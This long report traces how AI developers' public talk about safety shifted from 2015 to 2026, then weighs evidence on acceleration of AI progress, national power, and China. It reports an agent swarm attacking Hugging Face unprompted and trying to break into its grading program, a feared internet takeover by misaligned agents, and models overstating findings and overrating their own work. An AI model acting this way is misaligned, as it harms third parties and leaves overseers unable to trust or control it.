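OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to benefit humanity. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block foreigners' access to two models made by its rival Anthropic, and that November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. Between 2015 and 2026, the developers changed how they described themselves several times, and other people's opinions of them also shifted, often at different times.

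### Laboratories that promised safe AI, 2015 to 2021

Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI largely to develop AGI before a rival company, Google, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. In public, they stressed advancing AI for humanity as a whole without having to earn a return for investors. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

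In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Two years later, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still defends the company's founding theory of a "race to the top", in which rivals copy careful practices that win a company staff and customers. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

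Few outsiders paid attention to these laboratories, and some who did were suspicious. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, because people might use it to produce fake news. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, dates the industry's habit of advertising its own danger to that year.

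### Popular products and warnings of extinction, 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the leading developers were known both for their products and for their fears about them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, but none of the leading laboratories did. In May, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

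In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He argues that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This reasonably answers the question of what researchers would have done with six extra months, but he gave the answer three years later, as the head of a company that had grown enormously since.

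Some outsiders took the warnings literally, while others saw them as advertising or a distraction from harms that AI was already causing. Amodei himself came to dislike the tone. In January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, with language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He complained that opinion had then swung towards AI's opportunities just as the real danger came closer.

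### National champions, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI removed explicit bans on military and warfare uses from its policies in 2024, as Goldman recalls in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (2026). By March 2025, the company was mentioning China in every policy proposal it sent to the White House.

Dario Amodei's changing use of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" illustrates the shift. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024, he expected such a country mainly to cure diseases and relieve poverty. A few months later, an interviewer asked him what rapid progress would do for national power. He answered that the same country would speed up growth and science, but also analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones (ChinaTalk, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*). In a January 2026 essay, he described it as a possible threat to national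 security. Quartz counted the phrase 12 times in that essay, and thought the essay also read as a positioning statement for his company.

Some critics in these years thought the developers neglected safety. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left for Anthropic in 2024 and wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Others thought Amodei cared about safety too much, or pretended to. Big Technology's 2025 profile *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that some in Silicon Valley saw him as a "doomer" who wanted to slow progress and shut out the competition.

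Amodei told a journalist profiling him that he was speaking more forcefully because AI systems were becoming more powerful. Anthropic's annualised revenue tripled that year, from $1.4 billion in March to nearly $4.5 billion in July. Better models led to both his warnings and the revenue growth, so it is hard to tell whether the power of the models or the revenue led him to speak more forcefully.

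In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, it said only that it would ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Critics noticed that "safely" was gone, but that deletion means less than it seems to because the new wording is very close to a sentence in OpenAI's 2018 charter. Dropping the words about financial return was the bigger change. In May 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged in court that his stake in the company might be worth more than $20 billion. He was testifying in a lawsuit in which Musk, who by then ran a competing AI company, accused OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose.

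### Counting OpenAI's words

In *Competing visions of ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined OpenAI's language more systematically. They gathered 424 articles from its website and reviewed 180 of its research publications, covering December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, treating "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one, and counted each concept by year. They also read the documents that used "ethics" or a related word to see how it was used.

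Safety words appeared 687 times on the website in 2024, more than in any other year, and "risk" appeared 386 times. "Ethics" and related words appeared seven times that year. Over the decade, only 16 of the 424 articles used any of these ethics words, and 11 of those did so only once. The article that used them most announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included one. A larger share of research publications used them, 31 of 180, and two of the three papers that used them most had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

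The meaning of "safety" also changed. The word appeared in phrases about research problems around 2016, a software environment for testing by 2019, and committees, risks and governance by 2023 and 2024. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that safety had come to mean compliance and had displaced questions of justice and social benefit. They call this ethics-washing, which means using moral language to protect a company's reputation without letting it restrict what the company does.

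The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. How often a company writes about ethics doesn't show whether it treats people fairly, and Wilfley and colleagues leave the comparison of OpenAI's words with its practices to future research. The yearly figures are also raw counts, so they rise when OpenAI publishes more. The counts also combine different meanings of the same word. Mentions of "policy" on the website surged to 143 in 2017, mostly because engineers use the word for the rule by which a program chooses its next action.

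Still, the count helps put the missing "safely" in context. OpenAI dropped the word from its mission for the same year in which safety words appeared most often on its website. Selective evidence could therefore support either the claim that the company had forgotten about safety or the claim that it thought of little else.

### A changed pledge and a fight with the Pentagon

Anthropic had long promised to hold back a new model if it did not know how to make it safe, but in February 2026 it made that promise depend on its competitors. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the revised policy, under which Anthropic will delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic would therefore not hold the model back if it believed a rival was close behind.

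The change made Anthropic look more like other developers. Later in 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute campaigns against such risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+.

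In the same weeks, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted permission for all lawful uses, cut back its use of Anthropic's model Claude and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's account of the deal "safety theater" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies".

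Anthropic was willing to lose government business over its objection to two uses of Claude, but it had not refused to take part in war. Goldman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, as part of a targeting system built by Palantir, had helped American forces identify and rank targets in Iran. Anthropic's willingness to lose business is better evidence of conviction than most of what the developers have written, though the refusal also helped it commercially, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days.

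The dispute changed how others described Anthropic. The US government now called the company, which wanted democracies to lead in AI, a danger to American supply chains. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, described it as a victim, telling a court that the sanctions were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public stand. Google, by contrast, agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose".

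### The June order and the count of frightening words

In early June 2026 Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model, and Fable 5, the version for ordinary customers. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone, according to Duque (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. The government did not publish the order, and the public learned what it contained mainly from Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

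Less than two weeks earlier, President Trump had signed the softer executive order, which gave officials no power to stop a release. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, defended the change, saying that trusted partners had pointed out ways around the models' safeguards, that Anthropic had played this down, and that the government had acted reluctantly. Lawyers doubted that the order had a sound basis. According to Lawfare, it was far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export.

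Anthropic's critics thought it had brought the order on itself. The Financial Times had counted words about risk, regulation and safety in Anthropic's and OpenAI's official statements, social media posts and published articles from the first half of 2026, including those by their chief executives. Anthropic used such words about five times per 1,000 words and OpenAI 0.6 times, according to Digital Today.

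| Word | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 336 | 30 |
| Vulnerability | 128 | 10 |
| Safeguard | 121 | 33 |

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wrote that Amodei was "reaping what he sowed". In April, Altman had joked that announcing you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on people was a surprising marketing strategy.

Part of the gap arises because Mythos finds flaws in software, so Anthropic could hardly announce it without the word "vulnerability". Without that word, the other two still total 457 against 63, so Anthropic did talk about danger far more. But the count cannot show that this talk caused the order. Officials would have had reason to worry about a model that breaks into computers even if Anthropic had described it in positive terms. EFF saw the order as an escalation of the government's "war on Anthropic", but added that Anthropic had helped to make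 people anxious about the models.

The order also showed other countries the risk of depending on an American developer. The European Commission had only just obtained access to Anthropic's latest models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that export controls were very poorly suited to the purpose, because allies were supposed to be using the models to defend their networks. No government can switch off open models, and many of the best ones are Chinese. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic think tank, told Axios in *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that the uncertainty the order created was a big advantage for open models.

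Anthropic had its models back on the market by the start of July. Fortune (2026) described what remained as essentially a licensing regime that officials denied having, with rules they seemed to make up as they went.

### The turn in the autumn of 2026

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and they tried to break into the program that was grading them. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* describes a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", signed the same month by senior figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that society might need the option to delay, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

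On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had trained models there and at OpenAI for three years, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that many executives softened their language in the press and expressed more fear in private. One of his posts drew more than 125 million views.

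Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes Hubinger's estimate that there is a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Hubinger thought present models posed little risk but worried about what they might build.

Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon told Axios he left after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, which makes his warning hard to dismiss as marketing. But he also said he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He was predicting what competitive pressure would lead to, and he thought fear of OpenAI and China was already an excuse to go faster.

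Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as it was helping to build its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned swarm could do. He feared that such a swarm might take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Democracies would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and after that try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

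Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support, but their agreement was loose. Altman promised to let in evaluators too, while Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman also told Fortune that he would delay OpenAI's share offering until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

Others asked what gave Amodei the right to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. He thought the public should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Sacks, more rudely, told the companies to slow down if their models scared them, but to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge legal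 claims.

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony. The suspicion is understandable, because the essay that asks for an understanding with China also calls for denying it advanced chips.

### Trump's answers

Trump rejected the idea the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces". On 14 September he wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Garekar reports that Trump also called the danger "a hoax" by telephone to a conference where Jensen Huang of Nvidia was on stage.

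Fifteen days later he signed the voluntary White House accord on AI safety, together with OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a committee of directors to oversee these measures. Trump called the document "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and it does not limit the pace of development.

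The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. The term, previously used by people who feared or awaited a machine far beyond human ability, now covered every AI system the government wrote about. Trump still described AI as a race, saying "You're going to have a winner and a loser" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

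### Lawsuits from both sides

By then, plaintiffs were also citing the developers' public statements in court. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September). On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued the same four companies and Meta to block further development of the most advanced models, citing the leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*).

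The subscribers treated talk of slowing down as proof of collusion, while the non-profits took warnings of danger as an admission. A company's lawyers might well advise it to say less about slowing down or danger. That would be a loss to everyone else, since much of what the public knows about the risks comes from the developers.

Yoshua Bengio had meanwhile lost patience with trying to make the companies safer from within. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October, he urged safety-minded staff to resign. His advice contradicts Amodei's theory of a race to the top, in which careful people gain influence by working at the leading company.

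### A delay after the share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November Amodei announced in his second essay that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while it improved security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future ones more capable. He still opposed a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

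Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed a training run by more than a month, as Tech Trenches points out, so the announcement was less new than the headlines suggested. In the prospectus, Anthropic presented the delay as a risk that might reduce revenue; a month later, it presented the delay as an example for the industry. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date, so outsiders could not check the delay. But a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble, and even the very sceptical Tech Trenches blogger believes that Anthropic delayed something.

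METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks, work for the next six, and still make about as much progress as it would have made in 12 weeks a year before. It was delaying only one stage of training. Amodei had already argued that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

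In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objected less to the length of Anthropic's training delay than to the theory that a company can race to superintelligence to set a good example. He argued that this makes others race too, and that Anthropic's example is still woefully inadequate. Investors seemed untroubled, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though some of the buying came from index funds that had to add the stock.

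### Why the talk changed

Commercial pressure explains the retreat from safety pledges better than it explains the warnings about AI's dangers. When Anthropic narrowed its pledge, its annualised revenue had nearly tripled in about two months, to $19 billion, and OpenAI's stood at $25 billion, so stopping development had become very expensive. But in June, critics were saying that such warnings had kept Anthropic from selling its two best models, and a company that talked about danger only to attract customers would surely have toned its warnings down. Amodei made his stronger three months later, with a share sale approaching. A leading company might like rules that keep every competitor in its current position, as Sacks suspected, but that would not explain why rivals that were level or behind agreed.

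Political events coincide with some of these changes but not others. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Talk of China increased in early 2025, but the new administration took office and DeepSeek released R1 in the same month, so the timing can't separate their effects. In September 2026 the developers contradicted the White House, which they would be unlikely to do if they were seeking its favour. Politics seems to explain Trump's own shift better. The technology hardly changed between the "hoax" and the accord, but the midterm elections were five weeks away and AI had become a liability with voters, as Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) had reported.

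Amodei attributes the change to stronger models, and the order of events in 2026 supports him. Models began improving faster and the Hugging Face attack happened before the July statement and his September essay. But stronger models cannot be the whole explanation, because models also improved a great deal in 2024 and 2025, when by his own account the mood swung towards opportunity.

Sincere fear is compatible with all of this. In February Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and in September it called for a slowdown. This looks like its worst contradiction, but someone who thinks restraint helps only when companies act together would do both. Anthropic did delay alone in November, but the delay was short and came while the company was at or near the front, which is when the February policy allows for waiting. A delay by a company that had fallen behind its rivals would be much better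 evidence of a change of mind.

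## Is AI changing fast enough to upset the balance of power?

The balance of power is the distribution of strength among states. People who expect the first country with advanced AI to gain a lasting advantage predict that progress will accelerate and the leader will pull further ahead. Those who see AI as a general-purpose technology expect followers to catch up, and economies and armies to change slowly even if models improve quickly. Both groups expect impressive new models, so the release of one is seldom strong evidence for either view. More useful evidence would show whether progress is accelerating, how fast the economy is changing, and whether followers are falling further behind.

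### Signs of acceleration

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reported that progress had sped up on three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, but not on the fourth, which is based on a test called WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not been training models for such conditions. Some of the acceleration may therefore reflect what companies chose to train for.

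METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is stronger evidence, because METR saw internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the change. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

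METR also listed reasons for doubt, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they should.

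OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller change. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI put progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on its internal version of Epoch's index, 17 percent faster than Epoch's figure of 14. The two companies' figures are hard to compare because they use different versions of the index, and METR counted models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one could argue from public models alone that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos.

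In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that their newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and they are compatible with progress only doubling. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work overall would go about twice as fast. Even if that 55 percent took no time, the work overall would go only 2.2 times as fast. Any further acceleration would have to come from the other 45 percent, which might include choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish.

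In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents, working alone, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

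OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they had learned to give agents more suitable tasks, success rates would rise without any change in the models. Researchers still credited people with most of the core ideas behind the company's latest models, although one said that an agent had suggested important ones. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), in September researchers rarely gave agents high-level planning, and OpenAI expected computing power to become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappeared.

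### A small number and some famous proofs

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower scores are better. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, according to Pachocki, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Microsoft's newest base model scored 0.819 on the same test. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.82 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 44 percent, and a score of 0.76 means about 47 percent. If Pachocki is right, a difference of a few percentage points in prediction can accompany a very large difference in ability.

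METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that this measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The earlier pace was very slow, so the new one may not be very fast. OpenAI's scores had hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because the company was making most of its progress in later stages of training. OpenAI also used only a small amount of text for the test, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Still, progress should have slowed according to standard scaling laws.

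The mathematical results are easier to interpret because nobody can attribute them to a badly designed benchmark. In September about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026). On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). But the two rivals released their proofs on the same day, which doesn't suggest that either had a commanding lead.

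Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Thousands of agents can therefore try different approaches and easily discard the failures. No program can check a plan for defending Taiwan or reorganising a shipyard in the same way.

### Work that is hard to check

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a harder test. Two models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and had to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they had already been exposed to the method.

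*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that most evaluations of AI agents' research ability use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, and that agents are now making good progress on those tasks. In its two case studies, which used unpublished research questions, agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

In November Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and rated their own output above better human work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ greatly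 in their usefulness to an employer. The tasks came from one small organisation, but foreign ministries and army staffs do much similar work.

Software is easier to test than policy analysis, but a passing score can still mislead. METR's *Notes* list a March finding that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed a standard test. Measurements also become less precise as models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test.

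These failures are evidence against the idea that AI research will soon run without people. They are much weaker evidence against AI speeding up that research, since METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled while its researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant.

### Forecasts that were too low

In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts were close to the results on most benchmarks. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62 percent and the best model reached 82 percent.

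Forecasters did worse over a longer period. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted a score of 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94 percent by September.

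This supports those who expect rapid change, and it makes company leaders' forecasts harder to dismiss as sales talk. But the forecasters were mostly predicting benchmarks and revenue. A forecaster who was too cautious about FrontierMath may still be right that hospitals and armies will adopt AI slowly.

### Revenue and jobs

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. According to Todd, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion. Few companies have ever grown so fast, and their customers presumably find the products useful.

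Growth also seems to be accelerating. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing eight times a year in early 2026. But he points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times, so total growth would speed up even if neither company's growth rate changed. For example, if one company earns 90 and grows 3.5 times a year while another earns 10 and grows ten times a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2 times in the first year and 5.1 times in the second.

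Revenue of $100 billion is also small beside the American economy, which produces roughly $30 trillion a year. If customers gained five times what they paid, and all of them were American, the gain would be about 1.7 percent of output, which is about as much as American productivity usually grows in a year. That would be a large contribution from two companies, but it would not transform the balance of power unless it kept multiplying.

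The evidence on jobs is more ambiguous. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, a gap of a little under one percent of all employment, and named AI as a possible cause (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. Few firms could have replaced many people with AI at that point, so something else probably started the decline. Revelio Labs found that global call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, October 2026). Call-centre work is among the most exposed occupations because chatbots are an obvious substitute, so a fall of about 5 percent in nearly three years fits the prediction of slow effects fairly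 well.

### Is the gap between leaders and followers growing?

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so researchers often use the gap between open and closed models to estimate how far China is behind. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score to the day the open model's weights became public.

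| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Year | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 2026 | 175 |

Each of the three Chinese models is closer to the frontier than the last, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The gap also looks smaller when measured just after a Chinese release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open model.

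Other estimates are somewhat larger. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in mid-2026 the British government's AI Security Institute judged that leading Chinese open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months and cites an Epoch AI estimate of about four. The argument for a lasting advantage implies that the lead in released models should grow, but none of these figures shows it growing.

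Mozilla, which favours open models, also calculated that the length of tasks open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if Chinese companies keep up partly by training on American models' answers, that training can bring them close to the leader without putting them ahead.

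A gap measured in months can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi put that model about six months behind and wrote that the gap was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". The midpoint of the AI Security Institute's estimates of the gap fell from 8 months for 2025 to 5.5 for mid-2026. If the leaders improved at a constant pace, the difference in ability shrank by about 31 percent. If they were improving twice as fast by 2026, 5.5 months of progress equaled 11 months at the old pace, and the difference grew by more than a third.

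The evidence from released models fits a narrowing gap better than a widening one, because the pace of progress on Epoch's public index has not doubled. The gap may be widening among unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October. If AI research increasingly depends on models that only their makers can use, comparing public releases will miss much of the relevant lead.

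Average scores can hide large gaps in particular skills, as Interconnects AI argues. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them at hacking in independent British tests, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. That gap may not last, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33 percent, even though its maker, Moonshot, had removed material about cyberattacks from its training (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, October 2026).

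### From a better model to a stronger country

A high score on a benchmark shows that a model can do something under test conditions. Before this changes the balance of power, several more things have to happen:

1. The model has to do the real task reliably, including the parts that are hard to check.
2. The country has to have enough computing power to run it at scale.
3. Firms, government agencies and armed forces have to reorganise their work around it and build whatever it designs.
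4. The resulting advantage has to last longer than rivals need to copy or counter it.

Countries differ more in computing power than in their AI models. Kimi K3 is free to download, but its files take up about 1.5 terabytes and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Based on Segal's figures for each country's share of computing performance in May 2025, the United States could run about five times as many copies of the same model as China. A country that can put 10,000 agents on a problem has an advantage over one that can use only 2,000, even if the agents are identical.

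Slow adoption can cancel out a lead in developing models. Suppose the leader has a new model three months before its rival, but its armed forces take 12 months to put it into service. If the rival's forces take eight months, they will be using an equally good model 11 months after the leader got its own, a month before the leader's forces are. To benefit from being first, the leader would have to adopt almost as fast as its rival or have a longer lead. Hacking is the main exception because it needs so little adoption.

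AI may change the position of other countries more than the balance between the United States and China. Segal writes that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union hope to gain more from using AI than from inventing it. If the best models keep getting more expensive to build and speed up their makers' research, he thinks these countries might never catch up. Open models give them some protection, but in December 2026 the best open American model was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further behind than the best open Chinese model. A middle power that wants a strong model no foreign government can switch off would therefore probably choose a Chinese one.

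## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

No public evidence shows that the Chinese government is running a crash programme to build superintelligence. Several leading Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and Beijing is spending heavily on chips, robots and the use of AI in industry. The government's behaviour could reflect either little interest in AGI or a strong interest held back by a lack of chips.

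### AGI in China's plans

The State Council's 2017 plan for AI leadership by 2030 had mostly economic targets. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. Officials can help meet such targets by getting AI into factories and hospitals, without any progress towards AGI.

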